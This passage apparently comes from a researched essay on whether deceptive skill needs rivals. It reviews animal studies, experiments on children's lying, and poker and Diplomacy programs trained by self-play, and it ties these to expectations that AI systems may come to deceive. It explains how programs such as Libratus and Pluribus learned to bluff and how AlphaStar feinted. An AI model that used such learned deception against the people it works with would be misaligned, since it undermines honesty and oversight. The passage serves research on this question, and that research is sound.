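Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz have replied that the critics wrongly treat diet and social life as competing explanations. In *Four errors and a fallacy*, they ask, "How big a brain do you really need to eat a fruit?" They argue that a rich diet makes a large brain possible but isn't the reason a species needs one. Diet and brain size would then rise together even if social life had caused the growth. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 analyses, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022), found that social life tends to go with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body. This resembles the split that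 Wartel and colleagues found, and each side can cite a measure that supports its view.

Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compared pairs of related species. The species with the larger brain for its body also tended to live in larger groups, with a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dunbar then tested the six possible causal orders of group size, brain size and body size. Only the order in which larger groups lead to larger brains, and larger brains to larger bodies, was significant.

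This is weaker support than it sounds. A statistical test on living species can't establish which trait changed first, because an unmeasured third factor could have changed both. An earlier analysis of the same brain data found no link with group size, and Dunbar found one after using newer group-size figures. He also used the older brain measurements, which he considers more accurate than estimates from skull volume. But Wartel and colleagues got a significant effect of group size in the 2017 comparison by switching from skull volumes to a dataset built on those older measurements.

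Even if Dunbar is right, his account gives little support to the claim that deception requires rivals. He argued that primates formed large groups mainly to defend against predators, and needed larger brains to keep those groups together. In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to separate the effects of cooperation and competition with a mathematical model of how much energy a growing human puts into its brain. The mix of challenges that best reproduced human brains and bodies was mostly ecological, such as finding food alone, with a smaller share of cooperation and an even smaller share of competition between groups. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how skill turns into energy, but the model does test the effect of competition directly, which can't be done by comparing group sizes.

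### Testing the animals instead of weighing their brains

Brain size is also a crude measure of what an animal can do. In *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, Healy and Rowe reviewed more than 50 comparative analyses and questioned, among other things, what brain size means.

MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a non-social one. This suggests that group living favours particular social skills without making animals cleverer in general, as we would expect if social skill needs its own kind of training. But six species is a small sample, and larger groups offer more opportunities for both cooperation and conflict.

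Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, looked at competition more directly by comparing two closely related species that live in similar groups. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and fight hard, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more coalitions. If competition drives social intelligence, rhesus macaques should understand others better than Barbary macaques do.

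In one of the tests, a monkey watched a person see a piece of fruit move into a box. The person then reached either into that box or into an empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should stare longer when the person reaches into the empty box, and the monkeys did, for an average of 4.0 seconds compared with 2.9. Rhesus and Barbary macaques did about equally well on this test and on two others, which measured whether they followed a person's gaze and understood what she was reaching for. The main difference was that 35% of Barbary macaques, the more tolerant species, passed all three tests, compared with 12% of rhesus macaques.

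So fiercer competition didn't lead to better theory of mind, but the comparison has limits. Barbary macaques also compete, though less fiercely, and every monkey in the study was male and watching a human. Schwob and colleagues tested whether the monkeys understood others, not whether they could mislead them.

### Animals that live alone

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a more extreme comparison. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, yet they have some of the largest brains for their size among invertebrates. Many live alone, provide little or no parental care, and die after breeding once. Many also eat their own kind, which makes social bonds harder to form.

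*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 cephalopod species. Those living on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied than in open water, had larger brains. The effect was about two thirds as strong as that of body size. Species that gather in groups did not have larger brains than solitary ones, and if anything had smaller ones. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They don't present the correlations as proof of what caused the larger brains.

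Yet some of these animals deceive. A male cuttlefish courting a female near rival males can show her a male pattern on one side of his body and show the rivals a female pattern on the other. The display depends on who is watching and from where, unlike the fixed disguise of a hoverfly's stripes. This is good evidence that deception doesn't require living in stable groups. But the display doesn't require the male to reason about his rivals' beliefs, because selection could have produced a simple rule for when to use it.

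Other solitary animals have abilities that people once linked to social life. Anna Wilkinson and colleagues found in 2010 that red-footed tortoises, which normally live alone, could learn to walk around a fence to reach food by watching a trained tortoise do it. Tortoises that had not seen the demonstration failed. A general ability to learn may be enough for an animal to learn from another.

Orangutans spend much of their lives alone or with their young. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed orangutans, chimpanzees and bonobos films in which a person looked for something that had been moved while he was away. The apes tended to look first at where he wrongly believed it was. Macaques live in large, quarrelsome groups, but Schwob and colleagues say there is no evidence so far that they understand false beliefs. Social life today therefore doesn't predict which primates have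 this ability. However, orangutans could have inherited it from more sociable ancestors, and they may be less solitary than they appear. Dunbar measures their group size by the wider community that shares an area. He also thinks the aye-aye, a lemur that researchers usually give a group size of one, may live in scattered communities of about eight.

### Whether mates, predators and prey count as rivals

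Octopuses have no social hierarchy, but they must avoid fish and other predators and catch prey that try to escape. Piero Amodio and colleagues argued in 2019 that cephalopods became intelligent partly because their ancestors lost their protective outer shells and had to survive among predators without them. Many cephalopod species change their camouflage according to which other animals are nearby, and an octopus benefits when a predator falsely believes it is a rock.

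Predators and prey fit the definition of competitive social training, because each evolves in response to the other and many also learn. Mates can fit it too, because although they share an interest in their offspring, the male may gain by hiding a second mate and the female by finding out. The opponent is even clearer in the cuttlefish's split display, which is aimed at a rival male.

Cephalopods therefore refute the claim that deceptive skill requires group living, but not the claim that it requires rivals. Cuttlefish would refute the second claim too if "rival" meant only a member of the same social group, but that definition leaves out most of what makes competition demanding. Under the wider definition, every animal species has evolved among rivals, so there is no species without them to use as a comparison.

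This also limits what we can learn about general capability from solitary animals. The ideal experiment would include a capable learner that had never faced an opponent. Octopuses are capable learners, but their ancestors faced opponents for hundreds of millions of years.

### From species to individuals

Even if animals in more competitive societies do deceive more, that correlation would not show whether an individual needs rivals of its own to become deceptive. Selection among its ancestors could have given it a brain that works out how to deceive the first time deception would be useful. Or it could have inherited only a talent for learning from companions, and be very bad at deceiving if it grew up alone. Both possibilities would produce the same correlation, because each species' average comes from animals that had both the usual ancestors and the usual upbringing.

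Counts of deception also mix ability with opportunity. An orangutan that is alone has no chance to deceive others, so observers will record little deception even if it would be good at it. The counts are closer to a measure of disposition than of capability, but they also depend on how often an animal has something to gain from deception.

The absence of a skill in one species also does not show that the skill is impossible without rivals. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and in the model that Basava and colleagues tested, a species should have the smallest brain that allows it to thrive. Natural selection would tend to remove an ability that never helps an animal survive or reproduce. A large artificial network built for other purposes may have spare capacity that natural selection would have removed.

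Dunbar and Shultz, in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, acknowledge that nearly all the studies in this field are correlational. Researchers cannot rerun primate evolution with less competition, but they can raise young animals of one species, with similar genes, in different social environments.

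## Experiments that vary the social experience of animals and children

Western scrub jays bury food to eat later and steal food that other jays have buried. A jay that hides food in front of another bird often comes back when it is alone and moves the food. This is close to deception, because a thief that remembers the old hiding place now has a false belief about where the food is, and the hider benefits.

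In 2001, the psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported an experiment on whether jays do this if they have never stolen food themselves. All 21 birds were hand-raised and had the same experience of hiding and recovering food, but they had done different things in an earlier experiment. Seven had watched another jay hide food and then stolen it. Seven had watched but never had a chance to steal. The other seven had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, another jay hide it.

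Each test began with a hungry jay, 50 wax worms and an ice-cube tray full of sand. The jay had 15 minutes to bury worms in the tray, either in full view of a jay in the next cage or with a towel blocking the other bird's view. Three hours later it got the tray back, together with a new one, and had ten minutes alone to dig up its worms and eat them or hide them again. The jays re-hid these average numbers of worms:

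| Earlier experience | After hiding in view | After hiding in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and stealing (Davis, California) | 2.19 | 0.57 |
| Watching and stealing (same birds, later, in Cambridge) | 2.74 | 0.36 |
| Stealing only | 2.09 | 0.62 |
| Watching only | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Both groups of thieves re-hid significantly more worms if another jay had watched them, and they mostly chose new places. The birds that had only watched re-hid few worms in either case, and the difference was not significant.

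Emery and Clayton also tested whether being watched makes a jay more likely to move food in general. They had the birds that had both watched and stolen fill one tray in view of another jay and a second tray in private, one straight after the other, and later returned both trays together. The birds re-hid an average of 2.00 worms from the tray they had filled in view and only 0.14 from the other, so they were reacting to what had happened at each tray.

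This study comes closer than any other animal study to testing whether deceptive skill requires rivals. Unlike animals of different species, these jays shared an evolutionary history of stealing food and having it stolen. If they had evolved to re-hide food without needing experience, the jays that had only watched should have done it too.

Stealing was the experience that mattered. It apparently taught the jays something they later used to protect their own food, even though the experiment gave them no practice at re-hiding it. Emery and Clayton suggested that the jays drew on their own past as thieves to anticipate what another bird might do. This only partly fits the definition of competitive social training, because digging up another bird's worms doesn't require outdoing an opponent that adapts. The birds in the watching group had also seen food being hidden, but the experiment hadn't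 shown them a theft. A jay that watched one bird rob another might learn the same lesson without stealing.

The groups were small, and Emery and Clayton tested each one separately. They did not report a test of whether the groups differed, which is necessary to support the claim about stealing. A significant effect in one group of seven and a smaller, non-significant effect in another could arise partly by chance. Emery and Clayton also couldn't rule out that the birds in the stealing group had previously seen other jays hide food, though they were sure that the watching group had never stolen.

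### What the jays may have learned

The experiment became well known mainly as evidence that jays have something like theory of mind. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, built a computer model of a jay that re-hides food without knowing anything about other birds' minds. The model bird remembers where it has hidden and found food, and its memories fade with time. An onlooker stresses it, and stress makes it hide more, so it digs up worms it has just buried and puts them elsewhere. By the time it returns, it remembers many more hiding places than contain worms, so it keeps finding empty holes, which causes more stress and more re-hiding.

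In simulations with seven virtual birds, the same number as in the real group, the birds re-hid more food after an onlooker had been present, including when they got back a watched tray and a private one together. They did this even though they had no memory of who had been watching. The match with the real birds' behavior is less impressive than a successful prediction would be, because van der Vaart and colleagues adjusted several of the model's settings to fit the real birds.

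The model casts doubt on the claim that re-hiding shows an understanding of what other birds know, but not on the finding that jays re-hide food after being watched. The simulations didn't include birds with different histories of theft. Van der Vaart and colleagues instead offered a verbal explanation of why such birds behave differently. A caged jay normally has nothing to fear from its neighbour, which can't reach its food. Only birds that have stolen from a tray have learned that trays can move from one cage to another. On this account, re-hiding still depends on experience of stealing, but the birds learn from it about laboratory equipment rather than about other jays.

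Thom and Clayton (2013) tested the stress explanation in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*. They gave eight jays peanut halves to hide in a single tray, once in view of another bird and once in private, and marked the nuts to tell the two batches apart. The jays later moved more of the nuts they had hidden in view than of those they had hidden in private. Stress from empty holes doesn't easily explain this, because it should make a bird move any food nearby, including what it hid in private.

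In another experiment, Thom and Clayton secretly emptied the jays' trays. If losing food causes stress and stress causes hiding, the birds should then have hidden more of the fresh peanuts they received. They hid about as many as in a control condition with no loss, although they avoided the robbed tray. The experiments did not test whether jays also re-hide food while being watched, as the model requires, and hiding fresh nuts is not quite the same as moving old ones. But the results count heavily against the model's main assumption.

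A second experiment, by Thom and Clayton, supports the finding that scrub jays re-hide food after being watched. It did not compare thieves with birds that had never stolen, so it adds no support for the claim that stealing teaches jays to re-hide food. That claim still depends on the three small groups from 2001, though *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, presents it as established.

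The dispute over theory of mind has limited bearing on the question of training because, as *After 150 years of watching* points out, a jay that takes another's perspective and a jay that has learned a simple rule would both need much the same experience of hiding food and losing it. A jay that understood theft might, however, use that experience to invent a new defence when thieves changed their methods, which a jay with only a rule could not do.

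### Failed replications in another species

Other researchers have questioned the wider evidence that jays adapt to what a rival sees or wants. Earlier experiments had found that Eurasian jays, relatives of scrub jays that also hide food, prefer to hide it behind an opaque barrier when another jay is watching. In *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays*, both species preferred to hide the kind of food that the onlooker had just eaten its fill of and was therefore less likely to steal.

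Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, tested whether Eurasian jays could combine these two tricks. The jays used neither in the first two experiments, so the researchers tried to reproduce the earlier findings one at a time. Across five experiments, most with usable results from about seven birds, they found no significant effect. When they repeated the barrier experiment exactly, the jays put a median of 50% of their food behind the opaque part when another bird was watching and 44% when they were alone.

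Amodio and colleagues ran their experiments in the same laboratory as the originals, with many of the same birds, by then about five years older. They think the earlier studies may have overestimated the effects, since small studies with striking results are the most likely to be published, but that their own samples may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The birds might also have changed. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, note that some jays kept their nuts and hid them later in their home aviary, so they may have seen little point in hiding food near a rival when they would soon have a safer place.

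These results weaken the claims that Eurasian jays hide food out of a rival's sight and choose which food to hide according to the rival's appetite. They don't contradict the scrub-jay experiment, because Amodio and colleagues didn't study scrub jays, re-hiding or the effects of having stolen food. But they show that a published result from a handful of birds can hold up poorly, even when the same group repeats the work. The comparison between thieves and non-thieves came from equally small samples, so it deserves only moderate confidence until someone repeats it with more birds.

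### Magpies in large and small groups

Other biologists have asked whether living in a larger group, rather than a specific social experience like stealing, makes an animal cleverer in general. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness in Australian magpies*, tested 56 wild magpies from 14 groups of three to 12 birds. The magpies had to reach food around a barrier, learn which colour of lid covered a piece of cheese, learn that the colours had swapped, and remember which of several wells contained food. Birds from larger groups needed fewer attempts at all four tasks.

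The researchers also tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. At 100 days, group size made no difference. By 200 days, young birds from larger groups did better, and by 300 days the gap had grown. Three of the researchers, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, take this as evidence that the social environment affects how a bird's abilities develop, in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (2018). However, the researchers did not move chicks between groups, and an inherited difference could also take months to appear.

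Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, suggested that the magpies from larger groups might simply have wanted the cheese more. Larger groups may have more competition for food, and a young magpie would feel that competition more as its parents stopped feeding it. Competition would then have made the birds try harder without making them smarter. Ashton and colleagues had checked several signs of hunger, such as body weight, but had not measured how much each bird would eat if given unlimited food.

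Group size is also a poor measure of how much a bird competes, so later studies of the same population recorded who fought whom. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, compared these records with 82 tests of colour learning on 47 birds. Magpies that were attacked often, particularly in the breeding season, learned faster, but those that fought with more group members learned more slowly. Speechley and colleagues suggest that frequent victims have more need to learn which calls and postures come before an attack. They also found no sign that birds in larger groups foraged less efficiently, which makes Smulders's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

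Magpie groups defend territories against their neighbours, so conflict between groups might also improve cognition. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2026) found no link between how often a bird met rival groups and how well it did on four food-based tests, based on more than 400 hours of observing 89 adults. But in a more relevant test, which used recordings of unfamiliar magpies, birds with more experience of rival groups showed a bigger difference between their responses to one caller and to three.

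Magpies judge the number of opponents during conflicts, so a bird that often faces opponents may well get better at this without learning any faster in the cheese tests. If so, competition trains the skills it uses without improving general ability. The causation could also be reversed, since birds that are good at judging numbers may be more willing to join a confrontation. The magpies also had no one to deceive in any of these tests.

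### Cleaner fish on crowded and empty reefs

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, called clients. Some clients live within reach of only one cleaner. Others visit from further away and can go to a different cleaner if they have to wait. On a reef with many cleaners, a cleaner should therefore serve visitors first, or it will lose them to competitors.

The laboratory version of this choice uses two plates with equal amounts of food. One plate stays until the fish has eaten from it, and the experimenter removes the other if the fish doesn't choose it first. A fish gets both portions only if it eats from the removable plate first. *Brain morphology predicts social intelligence in wild cleaner fish* (Triki, Emery and colleagues, 2020) reports that in earlier studies, cleaners from crowded reefs learned to do this and cleaners from sparsely populated reefs did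 not. After environmental disturbances reduced the number of cleaners by 80%, cleaners did worse on the test.

This is better evidence for the effect of an individual's own experience than the magpie studies. Cleaner larvae drift in open water before they settle and have little choice over where they end up. Their placement is therefore nearly random, and cleaners on crowded and empty reefs are unlikely to differ much genetically.

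But the fish that failed the test weren't necessarily less able. When cleaners are scarce, visitors are more willing to wait, and a cleaner does better by choosing clients by their size or the number of parasites they carry. Triki and colleagues gave each fish up to 200 trials over ten days, while a wild cleaner may have to choose between a visitor and a resident about 60 to 850 times in a single day. The fish from quiet reefs were probably applying a rule that had worked well there. When the researchers scored each fish by whether its choices suited its own reef, the successful ones had larger forebrains. Competition seems to have changed which strategy the cleaners learned, without necessarily improving their ability to learn one.

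Cleaners can also cheat by biting a client and eating its protective mucus. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) report in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that cleaners from socially complex reefs generally treat a client better when other clients are watching. However, some of them trick larger fish by massaging a small resident client and then biting the larger fish that come for the same treatment.

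So the same crowded conditions make most cleaner fish more honest in public and allow a few to benefit from looking honest. An injection of cortisol, a stress hormone, can cause this deceptive pattern. The fish are unlikely to have learned a new trick from a hormone, so they probably had the ability already and the injection changed their inclination to use it. Bite counts from different reefs can't separate a difference in ability from a difference in inclination.

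### Teaching children to lie

Most three-year-olds are bad liars. Children get better at lying around the age they begin to understand that other people can have false beliefs. But as South Carolina Public Radio (2015) explained, both abilities develop by themselves and many things influence them, so their appearing together doesn't show that one causes the other.

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether teaching children about mental states leads them to deceive. They began with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in a game of hide-and-seek. As Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) describe the game, a child could win more by misleading the experimenter about where a sticker was. The researchers randomly assigned the children to lessons about either mental states, including practice at reasoning about false beliefs,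 or physical concepts. The children taught about mental states began to deceive consistently and still did so more than a month later. Those taught about physical concepts were much less likely to deceive.

Both groups already had an opponent and a reason to fool her. The trained children also came to understand how to do it, through conversation with a friendly adult. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers argue that the lasting effect shows the children were using what they had learned to solve a social problem, and hadn't just memorised their lessons. Soares similarly expects deception in AI systems to arise from harmless knowledge once there is something to gain from deceiving.

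The study by Ding and colleagues therefore provides good evidence that an individual child doesn't need practice against rivals to begin telling simple lies. It doesn't show how skilled at deception a child can become through conversation alone, because the children only had to send an adult to the wrong place, which is much easier than deceiving someone who has learned to be suspicious.

Evidence from deaf adults in Nicaragua also suggests that conversation matters. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create when new schools brought them together in the 1970s. The first generation of signers had grown up with an early form of the language that had few signs for thinking and knowing. As adults, they did worse than younger signers on tests of understanding false beliefs. When Pyers and Senghas tested them again about two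 years later, they had learned more of these signs and their understanding had improved.

These adults had lived among other people all their lives and had presumably experienced quarrels and conflicting interests, but that experience alone had not given them the understanding the tests required. The study didn't measure lying, though, and someone may be able to mislead others in familiar situations without passing a formal test about beliefs. It also compared existing generations, who differed in age and schooling as well as language.

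### Practice and punishment

Children can also discover how to deceive by competing. In another experiment (Ding and colleagues, 2018), young children who could at first barely deceive played a hiding game against an adult every day for ten days, with treats for the winner. Most worked out how to deceive the adult without any lessons about minds, and those with better theory of mind and self-control tended to do so sooner. In a separate study from the same year, training children to deceive in a hide-and-seek game improved their theory of mind.

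Young children can therefore learn to tell the same simple lie through lessons without extra competition or through competition without lessons. This is some evidence against the view that rivals are necessary, but they may still matter. A child who finds that lying works has a reason to keep thinking about what the other player believes, and this practice may strengthen the understanding that made the lie possible.

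Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee (2011) studied punishment by comparing young children at two West African schools. One school punished misbehaviour with beatings, while the other used milder methods such as scolding. The researchers left each child alone with a toy after telling them not to peek. Most children at both schools peeked. Of those who peeked, children from the harsher school were more likely to deny it and were better at keeping up the lie under further questioning.

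A teacher who punishes is in a kind of competition with the child, even though she doesn't want the toy. She looks for wrongdoing that the child wants to hide, and if she learns to see through excuses, the child has to find better ones. The harsh school may therefore have provided competitive social training without any rivalry between the children. It may have made them more inclined to lie, because they faced harsher punishment for telling the truth, and better at it, because they had more practice. Talwar and Lee couldn't assign children to schools at random, so differences between the families that chose each school may explain some of the result.

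### What comes with growing up

Lying also takes abilities that have little to do with other people. A child who wants to send someone to the wrong cup has to resist pointing to the right one. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of nearly four. Children who were better at controlling their impulses lied more later. So did children who understood that people can want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen inside a box doesn't know what is in it.

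Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying in this study, which seems to conflict with the training experiment. One possible explanation is that a child can tell a simple lie about a hidden sticker knowing only that the other person hasn't seen it. The lessons in the training experiment also covered several ideas about minds, so the teaching about false beliefs may not have mattered most. Zhao and colleagues also found that children who lied more were later better at understanding how beliefs affect emotions.

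Two meta-analyses from 2021, one by Lee and Imuta and one by Sai and colleagues, found that children with better theory of mind lie slightly more. Sai and colleagues found a similarly weak link between lying and executive function, the set of abilities that includes self-control. These abilities may still be important to a liar, because most studies record whether a child lies, which depends on disposition as well as capability. Counts of deception among wild primates mix the two in much the same way.

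Children sometimes lie to help someone else, not only to beat a rival. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hide-and-seek game so that a lie would win something for another person. Among 109 children aged three to five, the older ones told more of these lies, and children who understood false beliefs were more likely to tell them. Children can use the same skill to help others or to benefit themselves, so they could get some of their practice at deceiving while trying to help.

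As children grow older, they gain self-control, but they also have more conversations and more arguments over toys, and no ethical experiment could raise a child without conversation or arguments. Even the three-year-olds who learned to lie from lessons had already spent years among people who sometimes wanted the same things they did. Researchers have far more control over the experience of a game-playing program, because they can start it with none and choose all its opponents.

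## Poker and Diplomacy programs trained by competition

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built programs that beat strong human players at poker and Diplomacy, two games in which people routinely mislead one another. Each program plays only one game, but its developers published what it learned from. Some of the programs started from random play and trained only against copies of themselves, so they provide unusually clean evidence about what a program can learn from competition alone.

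### How regret leads to bluffing

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus to play the two-player version, which has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Nobody can solve a game of that size from a table of payoffs, as Kuhn did with his three-card game. Libratus instead improved through self-play, using counterfactual regret minimisation.

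For every action in every situation, the program keeps a running total of how much better it would have done by taking that action. This total is the action's regret. The method repeats the following steps:

1. The program deals a hand and plays all the seats itself. In the first hand it acts at random.
2. It picks one player as the learner and goes back over that player's decisions. Because it knows every player's strategy, it can work out what each of the learner's other actions would have earned.
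3. It takes the payoff of each action, subtracts the average payoff of the learner's current strategy, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
4. The learner now chooses actions with higher regret more often. Under the most common rule, an action with twice the regret gets twice the probability, and an action with negative regret gets none.
5. The program deals another hand, and a different player becomes the learner.

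We can try this on the earlier game, in which Anna has either the best hand or nothing and can bet 100 chips into a pot of 100. Suppose all regrets start at zero, Anna bets every good hand and bluffs with half of her worthless ones, and Ben calls a quarter of her bets. Anna updates her strategy first. With a worthless hand, bluffing earns her an average of 50 chips, checking earns nothing, and her current mixture earns 25. Her regret for bluffing rises to 25 and her regret for checking falls to −25, so she starts to bluff with every worthless hand.

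Half of Anna's bets are now bluffs, so a call earns Ben an average of 50 chips. On his turn to learn, his regret for calling rises and he starts to call every bet. Each of Anna's bluffs then loses 100 chips. Her regret for checking rises from −25 to 75 while her regret for bluffing stays at 25, so she now bluffs with only a quarter of her worthless hands.

The strategies keep swinging back and forth, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of each player's strategies over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium. Here Anna's average approaches bluffing with half of her worthless hands, and Ben's approaches calling half of her bets, which matches the algebra. Nobody has to tell the program what a bluff is. It bets on bad cards at first because it acts at random, and it keeps some of those bets because the other player sometimes folds.

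To make full-sized poker manageable, Libratus treated similar situations as identical. For the last betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion card combinations into 1.25 million groups. It used this simplified game to compute a rough strategy for the whole game. When a real hand reached the third betting round, it calculated a finer strategy for the rest of that hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the total computation at more than 15 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Communications of the ACM gives about 25 million, including computation during and between the days of Libratus's match against humans.

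In that January 2017 match, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialise in the two-player game. It beat each of them and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It won an average of nearly $15 a hand, with the big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets, set at $100.

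Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, extended the method to six players in 2019 with a program called Pluribus. With more than two players, the method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, but it still produced a very strong strategy. The self-play took eight days on one server, or 12,400 core-hours, and renting that much computing would have cost about $144. In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

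Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then takes the action for its real hand. This keeps its bluffs and honest bets in balance, as in Anna's game. It also requires Pluribus to track what an opponent who knew its strategy could infer from its bets, which is a small part of theory of mind. But Pluribus doesn't adjust to particular people, so it would play the same way against a beginner as against the professionals it beat with what Carnegie Mellon University calls a "massive bluff".

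### Why self-play wasn't necessary

Libratus and Pluribus show that competition can be enough to produce skilled bluffing. Both learned their basic strategies without any data from human games, and both beat professional poker players. Pluribus even learned to often open a round by betting after ending the previous round with a call, which many human players consider a mistake.

Libratus had a little outside help. Brown and Sandholm chose most of the bet sizes it considered based on how earlier leading programs had played. Each night during the match, it also worked out replies to three bet sizes that its human opponents had often used and that its strategy did not yet cover. It used their bets to find gaps in its own strategy, and mostly not to learn and exploit their weaknesses.

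Showing that competition was necessary would require a comparable program that trained without opponents and failed to bluff. Nobody ran this comparison, and Kuhn's solution is a counterexample for small games. Self-play has a practical advantage in full-sized poker because a program can improve its strategy one hand at a time. Every competitive hold'em program in the six years before Pluribus used some form of regret minimisation. But Li and colleagues have since cut language models' poker losses by about half with written expert advice and no self-play.

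The bluffing these programs learned is also narrow. Poker's rules let players bet on any hand while hiding their cards, so the program only had to learn when to bluff and how much to bet. It never had to invent a story or judge whether a particular person would believe it.

Other game-playing programs provide weaker evidence because they started from human data. According to *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues, DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to feint in the video game StarCraft II, sending troops towards one place to distract from an attack elsewhere. But AlphaStar could have picked up feints from the human games it learned from before it competed.

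### A game that needs allies

Coalitions are central to Diplomacy but hardly matter in poker, where the rules forbid players to collude. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, builds more units by capturing centres, and wins outright by holding 18.

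Each turn in Diplomacy, the players secretly write orders for their units, then reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so a lone unit can't drive out another. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player. The supporting order has to match the move exactly. If Germany supports an English move to Sweden and the English fleet goes to Norway instead, the support is wasted.

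*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that Diplomacy is designed so that no one can win without help. But only one player can win, so every ally is also a future opponent. In the full game, players negotiate privately between turns, and their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

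If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually score each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with twice as many centres as another therefore gets four times the score. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

### Self-play alone produces strange allies

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA couldn't calculate regrets for them all. One neural network proposed promising combinations, and another estimated how good the resulting position would be for each player. DORA then used regret matching, the rule in step 4 above, to find an approximate equilibrium among the proposals. It also tried small local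 changes to its best candidates, in case the first network hadn't proposed the best combinations.

DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and scored an average of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It still had weaknesses, because a program the researchers trained purely to beat it won about 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, DORA did badly when the other six players were copies of a different program. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it with SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. One DORA playing with six SearchBots averaged 11%, below an equal share of about 14%, and one SearchBot playing with six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. The same happened with two DORAs that had trained separately from different random starting points. Each scored 7.5% or less when it played alone among six copies of the other.

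This is probably because alliances depend on conventions. Two allies who want to attack a third player have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and several arrangements may work equally well. Copies that train together will settle on one, and a newcomer who expects a different one will waste its orders. Anna faced the same difficulty in guessing whether Ben would name her as his partner. DORA learned to cooperate with copies of itself by competing with them, but this didn't teach it what other players would do.

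In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. The self-play version was stronger among other self-play programs, but did worse than the imitation-only version among programs that imitated people.

### Pulling self-play back towards human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep the benefits of self-play without losing human conventions. They trained one network to imitate people, and then trained a new program, Diplodocus, whose planner assumed that each player maximises

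expected score − *λ* × distance from human play.

The distance measures how much a player's probabilities for each action differ from the imitation network's. A player with a large *λ* copies people, while one with *λ* close to zero chooses whatever scores best. Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of *λ* values and chooses its own moves with a low one, so it predicts roughly human behaviour from them while playing to win itself.

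The researchers tested four programs in 200 games involving 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was.

| Program | Opponents in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies that adapt but stay close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull towards human play for some copies | 26% | 3 |
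| BRBot | A fixed imitation of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies that adapt, with no human data | 13% | 32 |

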